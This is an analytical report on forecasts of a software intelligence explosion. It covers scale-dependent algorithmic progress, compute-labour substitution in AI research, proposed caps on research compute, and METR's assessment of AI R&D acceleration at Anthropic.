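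Anthropic uses much more compute outside a single training run than in it. At the assumed price of $140 million, a run of 10²⁶ operations would be less than 2% of the company's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, based on the figure in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You. Some of the rest goes to serving customers, but it could also pay for many experiments. A rival that could afford the training run might still be unable to afford the research that made such a small run sufficient.

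## Whether new algorithms need more compute to pay off

A scale-dependent algorithm is one whose advantage over the older method grows with training compute. It may help a large model a great deal even if it does nothing for a small one or makes it worse. If most past progress came from such algorithms, AI researchers working on a fixed stock of chips would make less algorithmic progress than the historical record suggests.

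Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implied that pretraining became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce that gain experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

### Removing one improvement at a time

In one study, researchers took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent, and retrained it. They then measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. The newer method of encoding each token's position in the text improved efficiency by 44%. Moving normalization, a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, from after each layer to before it improved efficiency by 87%. Different schedules for slowing down learning during training changed efficiency by less than 5%.

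Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, gives a factor of 21.7. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared the two designs directly, the modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Their explanation is that an old part works badly in a network built around newer ones, so removing one part at a time exaggerates its importance.

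They could not test everything, so they also used published estimates, which were factors of 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers. The combined factor was about 76, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

### The transformer's growing advantage

The LSTM, or long short-term memory network, was a leading design for language models before the transformer. It reads a text one token at a time and updates a running summary of what it has read. A transformer relates each token to all the earlier ones and can process a whole passage at once during training. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) explains that the transformer's method adds too much computation to be practical for small models, but lets large models make much better use of many chips working in parallel.

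Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and fitted the usual scaling curve to each design. The exponent, which sets how fast loss falls towards its floor as compute grows, was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. With these exponents, halving the remaining distance to the floor takes about 31,000 times as much compute for the LSTM and about 1,700 times as much for the modern transformer. The exponent for a transformer built from older parts was 0.089, so later refinements hardly changed it.

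Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the transformer's advantage at three scales, from the original version of the study:

| Training compute | Gain over the LSTM | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁵ operations | About 6× | Measurement |
| 10¹⁷ operations | 28× | Edge of the measured range |
| Largest runs of 2017 | 91× | Extrapolation |

Even the 28-fold figure depends on the fitted curve, because the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ operations. The 91-fold figure has some independent support. In the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, it matched the best earlier translation programs with much less compute, and Sanderson and colleagues used those results to estimate a gain of 20 to 50 times. Translation is a different task from predicting web text, but both methods suggest a gain of tens of times at that scale.

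### Bigger models or more data

The other large gain in the study came from a better way to divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* recommended spending most additional compute on a larger model. Under its formula, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as many tokens. The 2022 paper that introduced the model Chinchilla found that developers should increase model size and training data at similar rates. Under its formula, the same tenfold increase in compute would go to a model 2.8 times as large and 3.5 times as many tokens.

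The two recipes give similar results at about 10²⁰ operations, but the older one wastes more and more compute beyond that. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this from the Chinchilla study's formula rather than by training models, and got a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10²² operations, the compute budget they used for 2023.

The revised version of their study, from November 2026, divides the total gain at that scale as follows:

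| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% | Extrapolation from small models |
| Rebalancing of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% | Calculation from a published formula |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% | Assumption that the gain is the same at every scale |

Together these come to about 3,360 times. The first two account for 88% of that, but neither was measured at the scale that matters.

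In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho criticizes the original version for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, from small experiments to runs of 10²³ operations. The total is indeed sensitive to the gap between the two exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues changed that gap by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to almost 36,000. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but not LSTMs. However, the two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain in every variation Gundlach and colleagues tried, so that finding is more reliable than the total of 3,360.

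### Progress without a new invention

When an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, buying more chips can look like inventing better methods. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4, according to the fitted exponents. A company that trained the same transformer every year, using ten times as much compute as the year before, would therefore seem to be making its algorithms about 2.4 times more efficient each year.

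The measured rate of efficiency improvement depends on which older algorithm researchers choose for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever-larger transformers, all with mixture of experts. The efficiency of these models relative to the LSTM rises by about 63% a year, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2 and does not grow.

This also affects who benefits from a published method. A company with ten times its rival's compute would get an efficiency gain about 2.4 times as large from switching to the transformer. For models trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have increased efficiency just 20-fold. They estimate a 32-fold gain from better hardware over ten years.

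### Tests on two sizes of model

Sanderson and colleagues, a University of Chicago team whose work Epoch AI published in its newsletter, sorted known methods into two groups. Compute-independent methods help by a similar factor at small and large scales, while compute-dependent methods help mainly at large scales. Multi-query attention, which saves memory while a model runs, is an example of a compute-dependent method. It seemed unimportant in 2019, when researchers tested it mostly on small models, but became widely used once models were large enough for memory to be a problem.

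The team then trained language models of two sizes with and without several of these methods. Three compute-independent methods together gave a gain of about 3.5 times, even in a model with 165 million parameters. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse, but in the larger model they were about as efficient as the baseline.

That result fits the theory but doesn't confirm it, because the team never saw a compute-dependent method pull ahead. The team relied on published results for the large gains and measured only pretraining loss. Its 3.5-fold figure also includes FlashAttention, which Gundlach and colleagues leave out of their totals because it saves time rather than operations.

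Mixture of experts may also be scale-dependent. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. These figures conflict, since the larger gain comes at the smaller scale. But both studies found that the gain grows with compute, so the 88% share could be too low.

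### What AI researchers could find on fixed hardware

The case for a software intelligence explosion uses past progress to predict what AI researchers would achieve without new chips. Forethought compares two projections from the original version of Gundlach and colleagues' study. Algorithms become 21,400 times more efficient if compute grows as it did historically, but only 155 times more efficient if compute is fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. On a log scale, fixing compute removes about half of the progress. Almost all of the remaining progress comes from the one-time switch to the transformer.

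*On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a forum post about the study, concludes that an explosion from software alone is unlikely or would be quite slow. Looking into the evidence made Ho think an explosion is less likely, but he doesn't think the need for more training compute is strong enough to rule it out. He gives about a 15% chance that software could improve by five orders of magnitude in a year once AI does the research.

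The experiments provide less evidence about better data, which might continue to help on fixed hardware. Patel and Han trained models with each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. At the largest budget, better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain over the whole period and better data gave a 12-fold gain. These gains came at constant compute, though at a scale far below the frontier. Some gains from data may also shrink as models grow. Forethought cites a study which found that filtering out poor text helps when compute is scarce, but that not filtering is best when there is enough compute.

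Even less is known about how the benefits of reinforcement learning depend on scale. Reinforcement learning can reinforce successful attempts only if the model sometimes succeeds, and small models tend to stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Forethought therefore thinks the benefits probably grow with scale, but knows of no study that has measured by how much. Ho points out, however, that if new algorithms needed larger runs to be useful, the recent year of progress without much growth in training compute would be hard to explain.

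### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, accepts that scale-dependent algorithms make such an explosion less likely. But he argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that the effect is probably small.

He illustrates the objection with invented numbers. Suppose mixture of experts gives a gain of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and 4 at 10²⁵. Researchers discover it when the largest runs use 10²² operations, and companies then make their runs a thousand times larger. Anyone who measures progress at the end will credit the discovery with a gain of 4, although most of it came from the extra compute. AI researchers with no new chips would get only a smaller gain.

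Davidson answers that an AI company probably compares its new methods with those it used last year, when its training runs were only slightly smaller. In his second invented example, the company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and its best model of 2026 with three times as many. The left-hand column below shows how he guesses companies calculate their gain. The right-hand column shows the calculation that matters when hardware is fixed, which uses the new methods at the old scale.

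| | Usual calculation | At last year's scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute used with 2026 methods | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ |
| Compute that 2025 methods would need to match the result | 10 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Efficiency gain | About 3.3× | 2.5× |

The usual calculation overstates the gain, but not by much. Correcting it lowers the growth in efficiency, measured in logarithms, by about a quarter. The overstatement would be even smaller at a company whose training runs had barely grown.

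A reduction of a quarter could still matter, because the returns to research are so close to the threshold for acceleration. It would lower Davidson and Houlden's median estimate from 1.2 to 0.9, just below the threshold. But the numbers in the example are invented, so we can't use them to tell how large the real correction should be.

The reply also depends on how companies measure their progress, and Davidson is guessing about that. It is less useful to someone relying on public estimates like the 22,000-fold figure, which spans a decade of rapid growth in compute.

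### What researchers were looking for

Past researchers may have found scale-dependent methods partly because they were looking for them. A company that expects to train a model ten times larger next year has little use for a method that loses its advantage at that size. If its number of chips were fixed, it would have more reason to look for methods that work at its present scale, including some that earlier researchers passed over. In that case, the historical record would understate what AI researchers could find.

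The opposite is also plausible, because each new scale of hardware may have given researchers new algorithms that were easy to find, and that supply would stop without new hardware. Davidson and Houlden had already lowered their estimate of the returns to research for this reason, so reducing their final figure of 1.2 by another quarter would partly double-count it.

Forethought adds that the amount of compute available when an intelligence explosion begins could matter. If larger computers make new kinds of algorithm possible, AI researchers who start with enough compute for runs of 10³² operations might find many methods that would be useless at 10²⁷. Experience at smaller scales would then be a poor guide in either direction.

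### The measurements companies could publish

Outsiders can't fill in the right-hand column of Davidson's table for a real frontier model. They would need to know how well a company's newest methods perform at the previous year's scale, and how much compute the previous year's methods would need to match that performance. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) makes the more general point that AI companies hold the data needed to settle such questions.

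In December 2026, Kaplan released a graph of Anthropic's pretraining loss over time, after OpenAI had done the same. But such a graph doesn't show how much of the improvement came from new methods and how much from larger training runs. To separate the two, a company would have to train models with both its old and new methods at several scales, as Patel and Han did with tiny models, and publish the compute used for each run.

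Cost is unlikely to prevent the comparison. At $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million, and a company may already have much of the data from its routine scaling experiments. If a company's usual calculation showed a tenfold yearly gain and the gain at last year's scale were eightfold, Davidson would be right that the overstatement is small. If the gain at last year's scale were only twofold, most of the apparent progress would have depended on larger training runs. To cover all AI progress, the comparison would also have to include reinforcement learning and tests of the finished models on useful tasks.

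## Whether a shortage of research compute would stop AI researchers

Even if a better algorithm would work on existing chips, finding it takes experiments, which need chips too. A company that added a million AI researchers but no chips might soon have far more ideas than it could test.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls a shortage of research compute the best objection to a software intelligence explosion. AI researchers could at first get more out of the chips, for example by designing better experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. But once they had made experiments as efficient as possible, extra researchers would add little. Progress would then slow, because later discoveries take more experiments than earlier ones.

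### A ceiling on the speed of research

Economists often use a "constant elasticity" production function to describe how two inputs combine. Applied to AI research, it is

Y = [α × C^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, C is research compute, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. All three are measured relative to today's values, so they start at 1. The weight α sets how much compute contributes at the start. If α is 0.5, 1% more compute or 1% more labour speeds up research by about 0.5%.

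The last symbol, ρ, sets how well one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company minimising its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits what the company can do.

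If σ = 0.5, research behaves like a project that takes a week of writing code and then a week of running it. Infinitely fast programmers would eliminate the first week but not the second, so the research could go at most twice as fast.

The formula gives the same answer. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With compute fixed at 1, the labour term eventually disappears and leaves

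maximum Y = α^(1/ρ)

With equal weights and σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the ceiling is 0.5^(−1), or 2. The table shows how much faster research would go with more labour and the same compute. The last row uses a different formula, from AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

| Elasticity of substitution | ρ | 10× labour | 100× labour | 1,000× labour | Unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
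| 0.67 | −0.5 | 2.3× | 3.3× | 3.8× | 4× |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 10× | 32× |
| 1 (Greenblatt's formula) | 0 | 3.5× | 13× | 45× | No ceiling |

Davidson reports that estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap AI research at between 2 and 100 times today's pace. Epoch AI cited an elasticity of 0.7 from US manufacturing. Davidson calculates that this would limit AI research to about six times its present speed, even with an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers.

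### A formula without a ceiling

In Greenblatt's formula, software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Tadepalli analyses Anthropic's recent speed-up with a Cobb-Douglas function, which is the constant-elasticity function when σ is exactly 1. Ten times the labour multiplies progress by 10^0.55, or about 3.5, and the next tenfold increase multiplies it by 3.5 again. Adding labour can speed up research without limit, but making it ten times faster would take about 66 times the labour.

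The two formulas also give different results for a company that loses half its research compute. Under Greenblatt's, the company could keep its old pace with 76% more labour. Under the other, with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour would only just make up for the loss.

The last two rows of the table differ only slightly at ten times the labour, at 2.8 and 3.5 times the old pace, but by more than a factor of four at a thousand times the labour. A company's experience with its first useful AI researchers might therefore fit both formulas, making it hard to tell which is right.

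Both formulas assume that doubling labour and compute together doubles the pace of research. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) questions this assumption because a second research team may only repeat the first one's work. So AI researchers could run into diminishing returns even with all the chips they wanted.

### What four companies' spending shows

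Evidence from manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) therefore tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies themselves. They collected 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese company DeepSeek.

They assume that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for a given amount of research. The mix should then respond to prices as follows:

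ln(C/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

Here C is the amount of research compute, H the number of employees, w the average wage and r the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies used much more of it per employee. From the size of this response, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58. At that elasticity, a company would use six times as much compute per employee if the price of compute relative to wages halved. Compute and labour would be good substitutes, and a shortage of compute would not put a ceiling on research progress.

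Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, which counts experiments instead of operations. They divide a company's research compute by the compute it uses to train its models. This gives the number of "near-frontier" experiments it can run, meaning experiments large enough to be informative about its best models. Suppose a useful experiment takes 1% as much compute as training the company's best model. If the company gets ten times the research compute, but training its best model also takes ten times as much, it can run no more of these experiments than before, even though the first version would count a tenfold increase in compute.

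In the second version, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the margin of error includes zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra near-frontier experiments. The estimate is lower because each of these experiments has become more expensive relative to wages, even though computation has become cheaper. If staff could easily replace experiments, companies should have shifted their spending towards staff, but they did the opposite.

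Whitfill and Wu's two estimates therefore have opposite implications for AI researchers working with a fixed supply of chips. With an elasticity below 1, more AI labour can't keep progress accelerating unless each discovery makes the next so much easier that human researchers alone could have set off an explosion, a condition they find fairly implausible.

Which version is right depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. They apparently do for some methods, such as multi-query attention, but developers have for years used small runs to predict the results of large ones. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate. But they have better data for the first version, and don't choose between the two.

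The data on research compute are very thin. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Epoch AI's breakdown for the same company and year suggests the opposite, with final training runs taking only about a tenth of the compute for research and development. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

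The assumption is especially damaging to the second version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the data can't show what companies do when they can run more or fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

The first estimate isn't very secure either. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when the paper used a different method to calculate the price of compute. The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1. With equal weights, that would imply a ceiling of about 300 times today's pace, though the margin of error also allows for no ceiling.

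### How AI researchers could need fewer chips

Davidson gives several reasons to think AI research has more room to speed up than a factory does. Studies of factories cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, so applying them to AI researchers means extrapolating to increases of many thousandfold. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a staff of a company's best researchers would make progress six times as fast as a staff of its median ones. This is only a guess, but it suggests that better thinking can get much more out of the same chips.

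Economists also find that labour and capital replace each other more easily over longer periods, perhaps because companies invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks instead of years.

Some of the ways AI researchers could work around a compute shortage have no real equivalent in a washing-machine factory. They could test ideas on much smaller models, improve every part of the software and think harder about which experiments to run. They could also look for improvements that don't involve large training runs, such as better harnesses for existing models. Davidson argues that an explosion needs only one such route to work, while the objection requires compute to limit all of them. But that route would also have to keep producing improvements. For example, a company could use up the gains from better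 harnesses and then need larger experiments again.

More efficient algorithms could also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the company can run twice as many experiments on such models. It can also use its more efficient AI to do more research. In the production function, doubling both inputs doubles the pace of research whatever the elasticity. The ceiling would then rise as the algorithms improved, and the objection would be much weaker.

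This works only if the company doesn't need to make its experiments more ambitious as its best models improve. If it does, the savings go into larger experiments and the number of experiments stays the same. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments can't have tightly limited algorithmic progress in the past. Over the previous decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute, so the world could run fewer experiments near the frontier, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow.

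That is a good argument against an elasticity of zero, but it doesn't rule out a weaker bottleneck. The number of researchers grew over the same decade, which could have made up for some of the lost experiments. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale-dependent algorithms, some of the measured progress also came from the larger training runs.

Davidson notes that with unlimited AI labour, the researchers could do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads. The formula therefore can't be literally true for unlimited labour. But doing arithmetic that way would be extremely wasteful, since AI researchers run on chips too, so the point has little bearing on what a company could do with the chips it has.

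Davidson ultimately relies on a judgement about the maximum pace of research. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, he finds it implausible that the ceiling is below ten times today's pace, and somewhat implausible that it is below 30 times. He therefore thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.83 to 1. Within this range, he says, the exact value makes little difference until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold.

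This understates the difference. With a thousand times the labour and equal weights on labour and compute, research goes about 10 times faster if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times faster if it is 0. An explosion would still be possible at −0.2, but much slower. Davidson accepts that the forecast he published with Eth was probably a little too optimistic in assuming no ceiling. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise by five orders of magnitude in under a year with no new hardware. Ho's estimate of about 15% for a similar event falls inside that range.

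### Whether labour and compute are in balance today

The ceilings in the table also depend on giving labour and compute equal weights, which assumes that a little more of either would be equally useful today. Lowering compute's weight from 0.5 to 0.2 would raise the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.67 from 4 times to 25 times.

If a company has 100,000 chips and a single researcher, the formula with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.67 implies that unlimited extra researchers could speed up its work at most fourfold. That limit is obviously too low, because one person can't keep so many chips busy with useful experiments, and hiring a hundred more would speed up the work far more than fourfold. The formula gives a sensible ceiling only if the weights match the company's situation.

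An even balance between research compute and labour today would also be a strange coincidence, because compute has grown much faster. Suppose the two were in balance in 2012, and research compute has since grown 10,000 times more than labour. If ρ were −0.4, roughly the manufacturing figure, labour would now be so scarce that doubling compute would speed up research by only about 1.5%. Companies would then have little reason to buy more compute for experiments, yet they keep spending enormous sums on it.

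Either compute and labour replace each other more easily than inputs do in a factory, or raw compute is the wrong thing to count. The version of the argument that counts near-frontier experiments fits this history better. Frontier models have grown too, so the number of these experiments hasn't grown by anything like 10,000-fold, and a company would have to keep buying compute just to run as many as before.

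Companies offer top researchers huge salaries and compete fiercely for chips, which suggests that neither input is close to useless today. But this doesn't establish that the two inputs have equal weights, and a modest difference between the weights can make the ceiling several times higher or lower.

### What slower growth in compute would do

Research compute could also become scarce because companies can't keep increasing it so quickly. In 2025, Epoch AI expected each tenfold increase in a company's compute to add about a year to the lead time for getting more. A company could keep enlarging its training runs for a while by giving them a bigger share of its chips, but this would leave a smaller share for experiments.

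*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect the time horizon, METR's measure of AI ability. An AI system's time horizon is the time a person needs to do software tasks that the system can complete half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew exponentially.

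Their model takes the bottleneck to its extreme, because compute for experiments is the only input to algorithmic progress. The equation is

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is compute for experiments. The exponent β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ sets how much extra compute speeds up the search. Because ideas get harder to find, a company has to run more and more experiments to sustain its rate of progress. In the long run, efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of compute for experiments.

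If compute for training and experiments grows half as fast on a log scale (for example, twofold a year instead of fourfold), the time horizon also grows half as fast, doubling every 14 months instead of seven. When Whitfill and colleagues include human researchers and assume their number keeps growing at OpenAI's past rate, the slowdown is about 45% instead of 50%.

They applied the model to OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. AI that can do a month-long task with 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than if the trend simply continued. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

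These delays depend heavily on the assumption that only experiments limit progress. Whitfill and colleagues say this assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, so their forecast can't be evidence against one. They tested part of their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with several sizes trained in much the same way. In both families, time horizons rose fairly regularly with training compute. This supports the link between training compute and ability, but not the claim that a shortage of experiments would hold back AI researchers.

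The model depends on all the compute a company uses for research and training, which can keep growing even if individual training runs don't. So the recent year in which AI improved without much growth in training compute doesn't refute the model either.

### A cap on research compute

Governments or AI companies could also restrict research compute deliberately. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use their compute, let independent auditors check the figures, and shift much of that compute to serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on the share of compute used to make AI more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

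The cap would cover experiments, preparing data, training more capable models and running AI workers that help with any of this. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company without a cap uses 64% of its compute for such research and development. Cutting that share to 15% would leave less than a quarter as much compute for this work.

A simple calculation gives a similar delay. If the company's total compute quadruples every year, about the rate at which Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing, 15% of the new total will match 64% of the old one in just over a year, so the cap would set the company's research compute back by about that long. The delay would be longer if total compute grew more slowly, and shorter if the company already used less than 64% for this work.

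The estimate also depends on how much a compute shortage slows AI progress. In the forecasting model used by the AI Futures Project, where Larsen and Dean published the proposal, experiments become the main limit on progress once AI does most of the research. The model's figure for the strength of that limit comes from a poll of AI researchers, not from measurements.

Even a forecaster who thinks labour can easily replace experiments should expect a large effect, because the cap restricts both. AI workers need compute to run, so the company couldn't add more of them to make up for the lost experiments. If AI did all the research, cutting labour and experiments to less than a quarter would slow research by a factor of more than four under either production function. If the company kept all its AI workers and cut only its experiments by the same factor, research would slow by a factor of slightly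 less than two under Greenblatt's formula.

Larsen and Dean say they aren't very confident in any given detail of the proposal, but their estimate is still useful for comparing policies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help develop future ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, projects that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) recommends combining a compute cap with a waiting period, because the cap slows research immediately while the waiting period has longer-term benefits.

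## What measurements inside AI companies show

People outside an AI company can rarely see how it divides its chips or how much AI helps its researchers. Between September and December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released some of their own figures. These are fairly good evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research, but much weaker evidence on whether that speed-up leads to further speed-ups, because a company's rate of progress could double and then stay at the new rate.

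### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied Anthropic's internal records on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It also held about fifteen interviews with employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

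METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and someone can grade the result. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the team was not unanimous, and that a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR.

The public part of the case relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, gives the newer trend as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year earlier. Other ways of analysing the scores give different answers:

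| Analysis | Speed-up since October 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| Other assumptions, such as how task difficulty varies | 1.1–2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The second row is a better guide to how much is unknown, because METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR suggests that the 1.4 may reflect earlier Anthropic figures that were too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

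Adding recent unreleased models raised Anthropic's estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI.) Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change in pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay replotted the scores and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. In that case, part of the apparent doubling is a one-time gain.

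nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic simply got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI would explain the trend without AI helping with research at all. When OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024, AI agents were not yet good enough to be the reason. This is a serious objection to reading the AECI trend as evidence of AI-driven research. METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

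So readers have to trust METR's judgement on the hardest part of the question. One reason to give that judgement some weight is that, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also looked for anything that might stop progress from accelerating further and found no obvious bottlenecks over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too, so outsiders can't check what METR assumed about future chip supplies.

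### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

The interviews suggest how AI could have this effect. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they try many more now that AI writes the code.

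In informal polls, staff also estimated how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work, and the average answer in October was about 12 times. METR treats this as very loose evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, research as a whole may have sped up by less, because an experiment that takes an hour to set up instead of a day may still run for a week.

METR had criticised an earlier staff survey for similar reasons. Its May review (METR, 2026) objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

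A document Anthropic released in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate of just below 2 times, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but says they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

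Another estimate is based on the amount of code that Anthropic produces. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR put this figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had made researchers more than twice as productive (Kwa, 2026). The calculation assumes that a line of AI-written code is worth as much as a line from before 2025, which is doubtful because AI can easily write five lines where a person would have written one. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

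### Tadepalli's case for research compute

If AI lets researchers test ten ideas in the time they used to spend on one, the company has a good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli argues that METR's 80% includes the effect of those extra chips. He splits it between AI and research compute, and attributes about 44% of the acceleration to AI.

His calculation uses Greenblatt's formula, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Suppose AI doubles research labour and the company buys no more chips. An additional chip is then worth 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as much as before, because there are more ideas to test. If the price of chips hasn't changed, the company should keep buying until the value of another chip falls to its old level, which under the formula happens when research compute has also doubled.

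In general, if AI multiplies labour by K, the company multiplies research compute by K. Progress then speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45, which is K. On a logarithmic scale, labour supplies 55% of the effect and compute 45%. Tadepalli applies these shares to METR's 80%:

- AI's direct help to researchers: 0.55 × 80% = 44%
- Added research compute: 0.45 × 80% = 36%
- Everything else: 20%

If progress has exactly doubled, these shares correspond to factors of 1.36, 1.28 and 1.15, which multiply to 2. To produce this result, AI would have had to multiply research labour by only 1.74, or by 2.7 without any added compute.

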